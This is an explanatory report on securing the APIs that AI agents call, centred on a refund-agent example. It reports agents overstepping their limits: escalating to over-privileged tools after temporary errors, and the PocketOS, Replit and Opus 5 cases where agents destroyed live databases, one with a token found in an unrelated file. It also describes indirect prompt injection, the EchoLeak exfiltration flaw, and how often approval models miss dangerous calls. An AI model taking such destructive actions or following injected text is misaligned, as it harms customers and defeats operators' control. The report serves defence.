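An attacker could find this order by trial and error, and so could an agent with a legitimate instruction to get the best price. The draft recommends three controls for agents: strict validation of each request's format, human confirmation of high-stakes calls, and short-lived tokens with narrow scopes. None of them checks the order of calls. Both calls here have the right format and fall within the shopping agent's scope, and few shops would ask an employee to approve a $100 purchase. The shop can fix this by calculating the price at checkout from the full list of reductions and applying the 40% limit there. That works when one server holds the whole list, but limits that span several services need a different kind of rule.

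### Reaching the goal through a more powerful endpoint

When a call is refused, the agent receives an error, and agents often respond to errors by trying a more drastic call. Suppose customer 1042 has two accounts under one email address, and identity verification fails because it finds both. The agent could report the problem, or it could delete the older account to remove the conflict, since its token permits deletions so that it can close accounts for customers who want to leave. If order 5518 belonged to the older account, the record of that purchase would be deleted too.

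*When Lower Privileges Suffice* tested for this kind of substitution in 544 scenarios. Each gave the agent three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six could complete the task. The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error, such as a lost connection. Six of the eleven models used a powerful tool in more than 30% of scenarios while they still had an ordinary one left to try. GPT-5.2 did so in only about 10%, but more often as failures accumulated. It chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after one ordinary tool had failed in 13, and after two had failed in 35.

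In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same scenarios on eight models. In one scenario, an employee has a new manager and the agent has to update the personnel system. The ordinary tools make the change with the usual validation and notifications. A more powerful tool writes directly to the employee database and bypasses both. Two small Qwen models used a powerful tool in 8% and 6% of scenarios when nothing failed, and in 70% and 88% when there were temporary errors.

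The original measure also understates the problem because it doesn't count cases where an agent uses a powerful tool after trying all three ordinary ones. Those escalations were unnecessary too, since every ordinary tool in the benchmark works on the second attempt. Counting them raises the rate for Kimi K2.5, a large open model, from 18% to 87%.

Parkinson and colleagues labeled each tool with its level of privilege. For most models, labels alone mainly made the agent try the ordinary tools before escalating. Adding an instruction to use the least powerful tool helped more. Qwen3.5-397B improved most, completing 51% of scenarios without a powerful tool, up from 19%, though it still used one in 39%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely escalated in any condition. It usually tried each ordinary tool once and then reported the failure, which is safe but left most tasks unfinished.

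These errors were temporary faults, so the results don't show how agents respond when a server refuses a call because it breaks a rule. If the refusal includes the missing step, such as an eligibility check for order 5518, the agent at least has a legitimate action to take next.

The retailer also has to attach its rules to the records, so that they apply however a record is accessed. In the personnel example, the validation was part of the ordinary tool, and the database accepted changes that skipped it. For the refund agent, the deletion endpoint could require a closure request that the customer has confirmed on the website, and reject deletions while the account has an open refund case. A version number would not help, because the agent could supply the account's current version.

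### The PocketOS deletion

A real case of substitution took place on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. PocketOS, a small company that makes car-rental booking software, kept its data with the hosting provider Railway and was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Crane, gave his account in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway replied with Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts agree on the main sequence of events.

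1. The agent was working on a routine task in staging, an environment for testing changes away from live data, and ran into a credential mismatch.
2. It looked for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
3. It sent Railway one request, called volumeDelete, with the identifier of a storage volume.
4. Railway's server accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the live database.

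The deletion took nine seconds. Railway kept a volume's backups in the same volume, so the deletion erased them too, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild reservations from payment records and emails.

More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes a message of 27 April in which Crane said Railway had recovered PocketOS's data. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site.

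Railway's dashboard already gave people 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume. The API deleted volumes immediately, because it was built for scripts whose programmers had decided in advance what to delete. Railway has since given the API the same delay, postponed the deletion of backups, and promised to make it clearer what each token can do. The delay doesn't cover data erased from inside a database. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a later thread on Railway's forum, a customer who had lost data this way asked for the same recovery and was told that PocketOS's case was very different, because there the agent had deleted the entire volume and Railway had a snapshot.

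An idempotency key would not have protected PocketOS, because the agent sent only one request. A condition on the volume's state might have helped. Railway could have refused to delete a volume that a live service was using, or required each request to name the environment it was meant to affect. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If so, a request marked "staging" would have failed against a production volume. But the model generated that explanation after the event, and it may not describe what led to the call.

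People disagreed about who was at fault. Crane blamed Cursor, whose safety rules the agent had broken, but he blamed Railway more, for deleting without confirmation and for issuing tokens he called "effectively root", meaning they could do anything. Abdelwahab faulted the agent's interpretation of its task but conceded that Railway's token-creation process had steered the customer toward the broadest kind. Narrower tokens existed, but he describes them as limited to a workspace, project or environment, so it's unclear whether any would have allowed domain changes while preventing deletions. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that many users on X blamed PocketOS. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* criticized both the token's unlimited power and the decision to store it among the company's files. Tom's Hardware found no statement from Cursor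 or Anthropic.

These criticisms can all be right, because each describes a condition necessary for the deletion. Railway's part matters most for other customers. PocketOS can be more careful with its own files, but only Railway could change what one request does to everyone's data.

There were similar incidents before and after. In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a customer's live database while under his instruction to make no changes. In July 2026, Antipov reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that the newer Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups restored only part of the data.

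Such cases prove that an agent can respond to a minor obstacle with a destructive call. They don't show how often agents do this, because nobody counts the credential mismatches that agents handle without incident. The PocketOS case also doesn't show what the same agent would have done on a second run. It might have stopped and reported the mismatch, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually did in the tests by Parkinson and colleagues, or it might never have opened the file that held the token.

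## How hostile text redirects an agent's calls

Nobody intended to delete the PocketOS database. The agent hit an obstacle, and the text describing it entered the model's input and influenced the next call. Anyone who can write text that an agent will read can try to influence its calls deliberately. This attack is called prompt injection, and it works when the agent reads text as data but follows it as an instruction.

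Suppose the retailer's order records include a delivery note that the courier's staff fill in. In the note on order 5518, a dishonest courier employee writes an instruction for any AI system that reads it to email the customer's details to an outside address. Later, customer 1042 reports her broken kettle.

1. The agent verifies her identity and reads order 5518.
2. The server returns the record, and the orchestration adds all of it to the conversation, including the note.
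3. The model generates its next call from the whole conversation. If it follows the note, it reads customer record 1042 and then calls the message endpoint with the outside address.
4. The orchestration attaches the access token to both calls, and the server accepts them.

The attacker wrote part of one observation and never contacted the retailer's API himself; the agent made the calls. The result resembles the accidental email to the flatmate, except that here the attacker chose the recipient.

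The model can't reliably ignore a hostile note in an order record, because the retailer's instructions, the customer's message and the record all reach it as one series of tokens. Markers show where a tool result begins, and training teaches the model to give such text less weight, but nothing in the computation stops the text from affecting the next call. Some of the text has to affect it for the agent to respond to what the record contains. SQL injection exploits a similar weakness in databases, with an attacker typing database commands into a form field. Developers can prevent it by sending the command and the customer's data to the database separately. A language model can't receive instructions and data separately in this way, although some designs build a partial substitute in the software around it.

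### Direct and indirect injection

In direct injection, the person using the agent supplies the hostile text. A customer might tell the refund agent that he is a store manager and that the returns policy doesn't apply today. Chandramouli and Butcher pair this with an older attack on websites, in which a user changes an identifier by hand to open somebody else's record. With an agent, the user asks for the record in words, and the agent may fetch it with permissions the user doesn't have.

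In indirect injection, the attacker plants text in something the agent will read later, such as a web page, an email or a delivery note. In their draft, Chandramouli and Butcher give the example of a page with a hidden instruction to call an API that deletes a user's account. They suggest that indirect injection may be the most distinctive threat to APIs that agents use.

Checking the customer's identity protects records better against direct attacks than indirect ones. A direct attacker is the customer being served, so a server that checks every request against that customer's identity will show him only his own records, even if he persuades the agent to request someone else's. He may still talk the agent into a refund he isn't owed. In an indirect attack, the customer is the victim, and the same check passes because she is entitled to see her own record. Indirect attacks are also easy to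 spread. Anthropic gives the example of one hostile email sent to a thousand inboxes, which needs no particular target because any agent that summarizes an inbox may act on it.

A model can be good at resisting hidden instructions but less good at refusing malicious requests from its own user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or outperformed Claude Opus 5 on every injection test, but refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

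Neither kind of attack is visible at the endpoint. A deletion request caused by hidden text can be identical to one a customer asked for, with the same address, method, body and valid token. Many companies put a web application firewall in front of their APIs to look for known attack patterns in incoming requests. Chandramouli and Butcher consider indirect injection nearly impossible for a traditional firewall to detect. The hostile text is in the model's input, and the resulting request need not contain any of it.

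### The confused deputy

The pattern is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 article by Hardy, describes a mishap at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output from the company's compiler. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the company had given it permission to write to files there. The billing records were in the same directory. When one user named the billing file as the destination for his debugging output, the operating system let the compiler overwrite the records because the compiler had permission to write there.

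Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from both the company and the user but no way to specify which authority it was using for a particular file. Each part of this story has a counterpart in the refund agent.

| Part | Hardy's compiler | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Authority of its own | May write to files in its directory | Holds a token for all seven endpoints |
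| Reason for that authority | It has to save statistics | It serves every customer |
| Authority from the user | The user's right to write his own files | The customer's right to her own records and refunds |
| What the attacker supplies | The name of a file | An instruction in a delivery note |
| What the system checks | Whether the compiler may write there | Whether the token covers the call |
| Damage | Lost billing records | Private details sent to a stranger |

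Hardy considered having the compiler reject certain file names but found no rule that worked. The directory held other sensitive files besides the billing file, and a user with proper access might have a good reason to write there. A filter for suspicious delivery notes has the same problem, because many legitimate notes are also instructions.

A program has what programmers call ambient authority when it only has to name an object and an operation, and the system supplies the permission according to who is running the program. The refund agent works this way if the orchestration attaches one broad token to every call the model produces. The token is the same whether or not a customer asked for the call, and the model never has to show that she did.

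Web browsers have had this problem with login cookies, because a browser can attach a bank's cookie to every request it sends to the bank, including one triggered by hidden code on another site. The bank receives a valid login cookie and carries out the request. Chandramouli and Butcher recommend a cookie setting that makes the browser withhold the cookie from requests that start on other sites. This works because the browser can identify the site each request came from. A tool call has no comparable record of its origin, since the model computes it from the whole conversation and doesn't record which sentence led to the call.

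The comparison with Hardy's compiler understates how much an attacker may control. The Tymshare user could choose only which file the compiler overwrote, whereas someone who writes hostile text for an agent can try to choose the operation as well. The attack on an agent is less reliable, though. The compiler would have overwritten the billing file every time somebody supplied its name, while an agent may ignore the same text in one run and follow it in another.

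### What repeated attempts do to a small probability

With a conventional program, an attack that fails once will usually fail again under the same conditions. Non-determinism removes that assurance. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of redirecting the agent's calls, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% after ten attempts and 63% after 100. Making the agent deterministic would prevent an attacker from eventually succeeding by resubmitting the same text in the same state, but it would do little against an attacker who changes a few words each time.

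Real attempts are rarely independent, so the formula's figure can be too high or too low. It is too high when targets differ. Suppose an attack has a 2% chance of success against half of all agents and no chance against the rest. The average is 1%, but 100 attempts on one agent picked at random have only a 43% chance of succeeding at least once. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models against attacks, found that success rates against Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, also rose more slowly than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If the attempts were independent, the rates would be 38% for ten and 99% for 100.

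The formula underestimates the true figure when the attacker learns from failures and improves the text. A defender who notices the early attempts and blocks their source can bring the true figure back down. An attacker can avoid being blocked this way by trying many targets once each. A thousand emails with a 1% chance each produce ten successes on average, whether or not the attempts are independent.

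### Measured attack rates in 2026

Gray Swan built its benchmark of indirect prompt injections with AI developers and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The benchmark covers 37 scenarios in which an agent writes code, calls tools or operates a screen, and the attacks try to cause harm such as data theft or unintended payments. Gray Swan chose 1,804 attacks from public competitions, favoring those that worked on many models. Anthropic published results from the benchmark in September 2026, in the system card (a safety report released with a model) for Claude Fable 5.1.

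| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company, had an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. In tool use, the setting closest to the refund agent, Fable 5.1's rate was 0.0% even after 15 attempts. Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 involved operating a screen.

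These percentages depend on the attacks as much as on the models. In July, *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reported an attack success rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts on an earlier version of the benchmark. By September the rate was 4.8%, after nine scenarios and 670 attacks had been added to the reported set. On the July version, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time on a single attempt and 20.0% within 15.

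A determined attacker can succeed far more often than a fixed list of attacks. Gray Swan also makes Shade, an automated attacker that it trains on the same scenarios used in the test. Shade makes 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Opus 5 with extended reasoning, one version succeeded in 2.68% of attempts and never succeeded in 13 scenarios. A newer version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93% of attempts and at least once in every scenario. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test, because real attackers usually can't practice on the target and they risk being detected if they keep trying. That's fair for a company's internal tool, but a customer can practice on a public refund agent by sending it complaints.

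Anthropic can add probes that check each tool result for injected instructions before the model acts on it. The probes cut the newer attacker's success rate from 90.93% to 18.21% against Claude Opus 5, but only from 19.47% to 15.76% against Claude Sonnet 5. So a developer can't estimate the combined protection by multiplying a model's failure rate by a fixed failure rate for the probes. Attacks that get past one layer may be unusually likely to get past the next.

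In the same test, a separate filter that looks for dangerous cybersecurity requests redirected about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Every successful attack in that run was on a request sent to Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself was compromised. A retailer that picks a model for its resistance to injection therefore also needs to know which model will answer when a filter redirects a request.

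Attack success rates vary widely among newer models. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark by the security company PromptArmor, hides attacks in long office tasks such as analyzing a bond portfolio. With five attempts per case, the rates were 2.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra, 10.0% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 91.4% for Grok 4.5. The margins of error for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are about four points, so their order is uncertain.

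Developers vary in how much they disclose about prompt injection. In a comparison of documents from spring 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported how attack success rates rose with repeated attempts in several settings. OpenAI gave a single score, for known attacks on its connectors to outside services, and Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

### A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

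Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's emails and files. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in it called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). An outsider could email an employee text containing hidden instructions. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering a question, the instructions could make it put confidential text in the web address of an image, and the employee's browser would send the text out by requesting the image.

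The data at risk included emails, stored documents and Teams chats that Copilot could retrieve for that employee. The outgoing request was an ordinary GET for an image, and few designers would list its endpoint as sensitive. Microsoft already restricted which sites could supply images, but the researchers bypassed this restriction through a Microsoft service on the approved list. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers before the disclosure, so customers had nothing to install. It said no customers had been affected.

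### Whether a low rate is low enough

Expert opinion has shifted as models have improved. In August 2025, Willison (2025) quoted the security specialist Bruce Schneier as saying that "we have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." In July 2026, Schneier wrote that preventing injection was still impossible in general, but that developers were getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

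Attacks got through in far fewer scenarios in September's screen-operating test than in February's. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 without added safeguards had a 78.6% chance of getting through by the 200th attempt. That percentage corresponds to 11 of 14 scenarios. In September, attacks on Fable 5.1 got through in two of 14 scenarios, also with 200 attempts at each.

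The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attack on Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, and contrasts this with OpenAI's admission that the problem may never be fully solved. In September, with Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, Fable 5.1 withstood ten attempts in each of 110 browser scenarios. But even if those 1,100 attempts were independent, a true attack success rate of 0.27% would still produce no successes about one time in twenty. The attacks were also first developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the test provides little evidence of how Fable 5.1 would withstand an attacker who adapts to it.

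Even a low success rate for hostile messages can be unacceptable at an endpoint whose effects nobody can undo, because the attacker controls the number of attempts. At a rate of 0.1%, a thousand messages produce one success on average, and the attacker can always send another thousand. A retailer can treat an occasional $40 refund as a cost of business, like shoplifting, but deleting another customer's account harms that customer however low the rate is. Some people argue that any rate above zero is unacceptable at such an endpoint, but that standard would also rule out human staff, since callers deceive them too.

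Such attacks succeed less often against better models, but the retailer can't know the success rate of text that nobody has written yet. It can still protect a particular endpoint with checks that work whatever that rate is. Chandramouli and Butcher recommend human confirmation for high-stakes calls. This confirmation has to take place outside the agent's control, since hostile text could otherwise lead the agent to supply it. Similarly, a deletion endpoint that requires the customer's own closure request would reject an injected deletion for any customer who hasn't made one, even if the model follows the hostile text every time.

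## Limiting what an agent's credentials and single calls can do

Requiring the customer herself to request an account closure protects her account because the model's output can't substitute for her request. The retailer can apply the same principle to everything the agent does. It can't predict which sequence of calls the agent will choose, but it controls which calls its servers accept, so it can limit the damage from the worst sequence.

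Suppose the servers accept at most *n* calls to a given endpoint, and one call there can do at most *L* of damage. Then, whatever the agent does,

total damage ≤ Σ n × L,

where the sum runs over all the endpoints. With at most two refunds of at most $40 each, the refund endpoint contributes $80. An endpoint that the agent's credentials don't cover contributes nothing. The limit is the same whether a bad call results from random sampling, a rounding difference or a hostile delivery note. It contains no probability, so an attacker can't exceed it by trying again, as long as *n* counts all the attempts.

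The formula adds up the damage from each call, which doesn't work for some disclosures because harmless fragments can reveal something sensitive in combination. The sum also has to include every credential the agent can reach, even one nobody meant it to have, like the token in the PocketOS case. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, warns that agents may find such forgotten credentials and that companies often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

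### Three controls in the NIST draft

The draft by Chandramouli and Butcher recommends three controls for APIs that agents call. Each one stops some failures and leaves others open.

| Control | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Strict schema validation | A refund call with an extra field that triggers hidden logic | A well-formed refund to customer 1024 instead of 1042 |
| Confirmation outside the agent's control | A deletion that the approver recognizes as wrong | A deletion that the approver accepts without reading |
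| Short-lived, scoped tokens | Calls to endpoints the task doesn't need, and later use of a stolen token | Misuse of a permitted endpoint before the token expires |

A schema is a machine-readable description of the fields a request may contain. Under strict validation, the server rejects any request that doesn't match the schema exactly. An older web flaw described in the draft shows why extra fields are dangerous. Some web frameworks copy every field of a request into the database record, so a user who updates her email address and adds "role: admin" can make herself an administrator. Similarly, if the retailer's refund endpoint still had a test option that skipped the eligibility check, an agent could trigger it by adding that field to a request.

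The retailer can also cap the refund amount at $100 and replace the free-text reason with a choice of five codes, so that the agent can't copy private facts into that field. But 1024 and 1042 are both valid customer numbers, so a schema would accept either one, even if it belonged to the wrong customer.

A short token lifetime mainly limits what a thief can do with a stolen token. It does little against the agent's mistakes, because an agent can do damage within seconds of receiving a token, as the PocketOS agent did. The token's scope matters more, and the draft recommends limiting each token to the endpoints the task needs. But a refund case needs the refund endpoint, and an agent with a token for that endpoint could still refund any order.

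### Whose authority the agent uses

To narrow the token further, the retailer has to record in it whom the agent is working for. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues for trading one token for another, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. In impersonation, the new token identifies only the customer, so the server can't distinguish the agent's calls from hers. In delegation, the token identifies both her and the agent. Delegation suits the retailer better because the server can let the customer close her account on the website but refuse the same request from an agent acting for her.

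For the broken kettle, delegation could work as follows.

1. The customer logs in. The retailer's authorization server, the program that issues tokens, gives the website a token that identifies her as customer 1042.
2. The orchestration obtains a separate credential that identifies the refund agent.
3. After the eligibility check succeeds, the orchestration sends both tokens to the authorization server and requests one that permits a $40 refund on order 5518. In the standard's terms, the customer's is the subject token and the agent's is the actor token.
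4. The authorization server validates both tokens and looks up the order and the eligibility decision in the retailer's own records. If everything agrees, it issues a new token for that refund.
5. The orchestration attaches the new token to the refund call. The refund endpoint compares the customer, order and amount in the request with those in the token, and pays only if they match.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) applies existing standards to agents. It requires every agent to have a unique identifier. It recommends short-lived credentials and advises against fixed API keys, which don't prove who is using them. It also forbids giving the model access to any credential, because hostile text could cause the model to disclose it. In the paper's example, only the orchestration layer handles the tokens.

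The lookup in the fourth step is essential. If the orchestration instead copied the order number from the model's output, and the authorization server granted whatever the orchestration requested, hostile text could cause the server to issue a very narrow token for the wrong order. Kasselman and colleagues leave open how to turn a task, usually written in natural language, into a list of permissions. The retailer can do this in ordinary code for refunds, because the order and the eligibility decision determine what to permit. No comparable record determines the permissions for a request such as "sort out my account."

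Exchanging a token also doesn't tie the new token to the old one. If the customer reports her account stolen and the retailer cancels her login, the refund token normally keeps working until it expires, unless the retailer passes the cancellation on. This is another reason to give the refund token a short lifetime, such as the one minute used in the standard's example.

### A token for one refund

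An ordinary scope is a fixed label such as "refunds". Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell explain in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* that such labels work for permissions like reading a profile but can't express permission to transfer 45 euros to a particular merchant. Their standard adds a structured field for these details, which the retailer could use to replace the broad scope with permission for one refund.

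| | Scope "refunds" | Token for this refund |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Any | 1042 |
| Order | Any | 5518 |
| Amount per call | Up to the endpoint's limit of $100 | At most $40 |
| Lifetime | One hour | Five minutes |
| Caller | "support" | Refund agent, acting for customer 1042 |
| Number of uses | Unlimited | One, if the server keeps count |

The server has to enforce the limit in the last row, because a token doesn't record how often an agent has used it. If the server kept no record of completed refunds, the agent could use the $40 token repeatedly for five minutes.

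The details are also easy to get wrong, because every action listed in a permission applies to every type of data listed in it. If the retailer wants an agent to read order histories and change contact details, but puts both actions and both types of data in one permission, the token also lets the agent change order histories. Two separate permissions avoid this. Lodderstedt and colleagues provide no general method for deciding whether one set of details is narrower than another, so the retailer has to write its own rule that a $30 refund falls within a $40 permission.

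In large systems, an agent's token can also be stolen when one service passes it to another. If the refund service forwards the token to a payment service and it ends up in a log file, a thief could use it for a different transaction. Kasselman and colleagues recommend exchanging the agent's token for a transaction token, which works only for that transaction and becomes invalid if someone changes details such as the amount.

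### Standards for agent identity in late 2026

Token exchange and rich authorization requests became standards in January 2020 and May 2023, and neither depends on language models, but there is no agreed way yet to combine them for agents. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, points out that existing standards don't represent an agent acting for a user consistently across different kinds of token. A server might therefore recognize the agent's identity in one company's tokens and overlook it in another's.

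The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has several proposals to fill this gap. Its working group on the identity of software services adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and, by September 2026, had replaced it with its own draft. The *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework*, an individual's proposal to the IETF from July, combines many of the same parts with evidence of the user's consent and delegation through several agents. These proposals are still drafts, so companies that adopt them early may have to change their systems later.

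NIST is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) set out ideas for a project in February. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a notice for a November talk, reports more than 600 formal responses and a planned project to demonstrate how agents can prove their identity and obtain permission. The project page of NIST's cybersecurity center, the NCCoE, is titled *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" is short for "Super Intelligence", the page's current term for AI). It offers a summary of the comments and still invites more. The center had not yet drafted a description of the project.

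The retailer can restrict refunds without waiting for any of this, because it runs both the authorization server and the refund endpoint. The gaps matter more for an agent that works across several companies' APIs.

### Capabilities instead of ambient authority

A narrow token doesn't fully solve the confused deputy problem. If the orchestration holds tokens for several open cases and attaches whichever one fits the model's call, it still has ambient authority, though over a smaller set of orders. Hostile text in one case could lead the model to make a call on an order in another, and the orchestration would attach the token that permits it.

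A capability is an unforgeable reference that identifies an object and grants permission to use it. With capabilities, a customer of Hardy's compiler would have passed it a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A customer without access to the billing file would have had no capability for that file to pass, and the compiler would have kept its own separate capability for the statistics file.

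The retailer can do something similar for the refund agent by changing the tool descriptions so that the refund tool no longer takes a customer or order number. The orchestration would hold the actual token and give the model only a short label, such as "refund A", which stands for the refund of order 5518 and works only in this conversation. If a delivery note contains an instruction to refund order 6021, the agent has no label for that order, and making one up has no effect.

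When the model uses labels for capabilities instead of writing customer numbers, it can't write the wrong number. Hostile text can still tell the agent to use the labels it has. Capabilities also make it harder to check who has access. A conventional permission list shows who may refund order 5518, but with capabilities a company has to find out who holds one for that order. Most capabilities expire within minutes, which reduces this problem.

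### What a human approver has to see

Some calls are too damaging to allow without a person's confirmation, even with a narrow token. Kasselman and colleagues describe a way to get this confirmation outside the agent's control, in which the authorization server sends a notification to the approver's phone and issues the token only after approval. They argue that a click on "allow" in the agent's own window is not sufficient authorization, because the server protecting the data has no proof of the click. They acknowledge that the protocol they suggest fits poorly when an agent needs approval in the middle of a task.

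The notification should give the approver enough information to judge the call. A supervisor who sees only "Approve the next step in resolving this complaint?" cannot tell what the call would do. A better message would be "Refund $40 to customer 1042 for a kettle, order 5518, delivered 12 days ago, no earlier refund." The server should build this text from the request and its own records, since hostile text could influence any summary the model writes. It should also state the call's consequences instead of just giving identifiers. The PocketOS request identified a storage volume, and someone who saw only the identifier could not have known that the volume held the live database.

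An approval should cover one exact call. If the agent changes the amount or recipient afterward, the server has to ask again.

The choice of approver depends on who would bear the loss. The customer should confirm the closure of her own account, but someone else should approve an exception to the returns policy, because she would receive the money.

### How often people approve

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve nearly all of its permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports an approval rate of 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. Most of the commands were probably safe, so these rates don't prove that users were careless.

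In a controlled experiment, Anthropic tested whether people notice dangerous commands in permission prompts. It gave 1,053 paid professional testers a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

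The testers had none of their own files at risk in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than developers at work. Anthropic also published the result to support a product change that removes most prompts. Even if real users caught dangerous commands three times as often, they would still approve 59% of them.

NIST's post compares this habit to an attack in which criminals send login notifications to a phone until its owner approves one. An agent that asks for approval too often can train its users to give in the same way, even without an attacker. Reviewing requests also takes time. If a supervisor spent 30 seconds on each of the refund agent's 1,000 daily cases, the reviews would take more than eight hours a day.

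Asking people to make fewer, larger decisions may help. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented but only 3% of its individual permission requests. Some of those rejections were probably disagreements about how to write the software, so the figures don't show that people are better at spotting danger in a plan. The retailer could require human approval only for refunds above $75. It would have to apply that threshold to the total refunded on an order, because an agent could otherwise split a $100 refund into two of $50.

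### A model as the approver

In auto mode, Claude Code has a second model check most of the calls that could do damage and block those it considers dangerous or outside the user's instructions. In the experiment, the second model blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands (89%). The testers had refused six of the 116 it allowed, so using both checks would have raised the total only slightly, to 943 (89.6%).

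The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's explanations, which might sway the reviewer's decision, and the tool results, which might contain hostile text. Without them, the reviewer can't determine where a tool call's arguments came from. If the user asked to cancel "my job" and the agent supplied a job number, the reviewer can't determine whether the agent looked it up or invented it.

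In Anthropic's March tests, which used real examples, the reviewer blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls and missed 17% of 52 dangerous calls in which agents had exceeded their instructions. Because the second sample was small, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it could treat a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a higher miss rate, partly because auto mode did not check file edits.

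A model that reviews calls can stop more bad ones than a tired person can, but it doesn't limit the damage from a call it misses. If it misses 11% of dangerous deletions, one will get through after enough attempts. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Previews, spending limits and rate limits

A preview shows what a call would do without doing it. For a deletion, the server might return "one account, 14 orders, one open refund case" and a preview number. The deletion endpoint then accepts a request only if it includes that number and the records haven't changed since the preview. As a related safeguard, Claude Code gives its reviewing model a list of the files with changes before running a command that could discard unsaved work.

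Previews require an extra call and extra programming, and their results can contain confidential data. They also help only if someone acts on them. An agent that mistakes a live account for a duplicate may see "14 orders" in the preview and delete the account anyway, so for the most damaging calls the preview should go to the human approver.

Spending limits work without human review. The retailer can cap the amount of one refund, the total per order and the total per day. The server has to reserve the money before it pays. Otherwise, it could check ten simultaneous requests against the same $40 left in the day's budget and approve them all.

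Rate limits restrict how many calls the server accepts in a given period. Chandramouli and Butcher suggest stricter limits for riskier operations, for example ten reads for every five updates and one creation or deletion. They also suggest limiting how many objects each user, API key and network address can retrieve.

These counts need adjusting for an agent. All of the refund agent's requests may come from one network address with one credential, so a limit on either would count 1,000 customers as a single caller. A limit high enough for all of them would let the agent read hundreds of records in one hijacked conversation. The retailer should count requests per customer, using the customer named in the token, and keep a second limit on the agent's total requests.

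Every limit will eventually block legitimate requests. If a faulty batch of kettles leads to hundreds of valid refund claims in one day, the daily limit will stop some of those payments. An attacker could also use up the limit to delay other customers' refunds. The retailer therefore needs staff who can raise the limit, and the agent must not have permission to raise it.

### Delayed deletion, backups and the duty to erase

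The retailer can make an irreversible call reversible by delaying its final effect. When the agent calls the deletion endpoint, the server hides the account and schedules a separate program to erase it 48 hours later. The agent's credentials must not let it shorten the delay or call that program, since it might do either to get around an obstacle.

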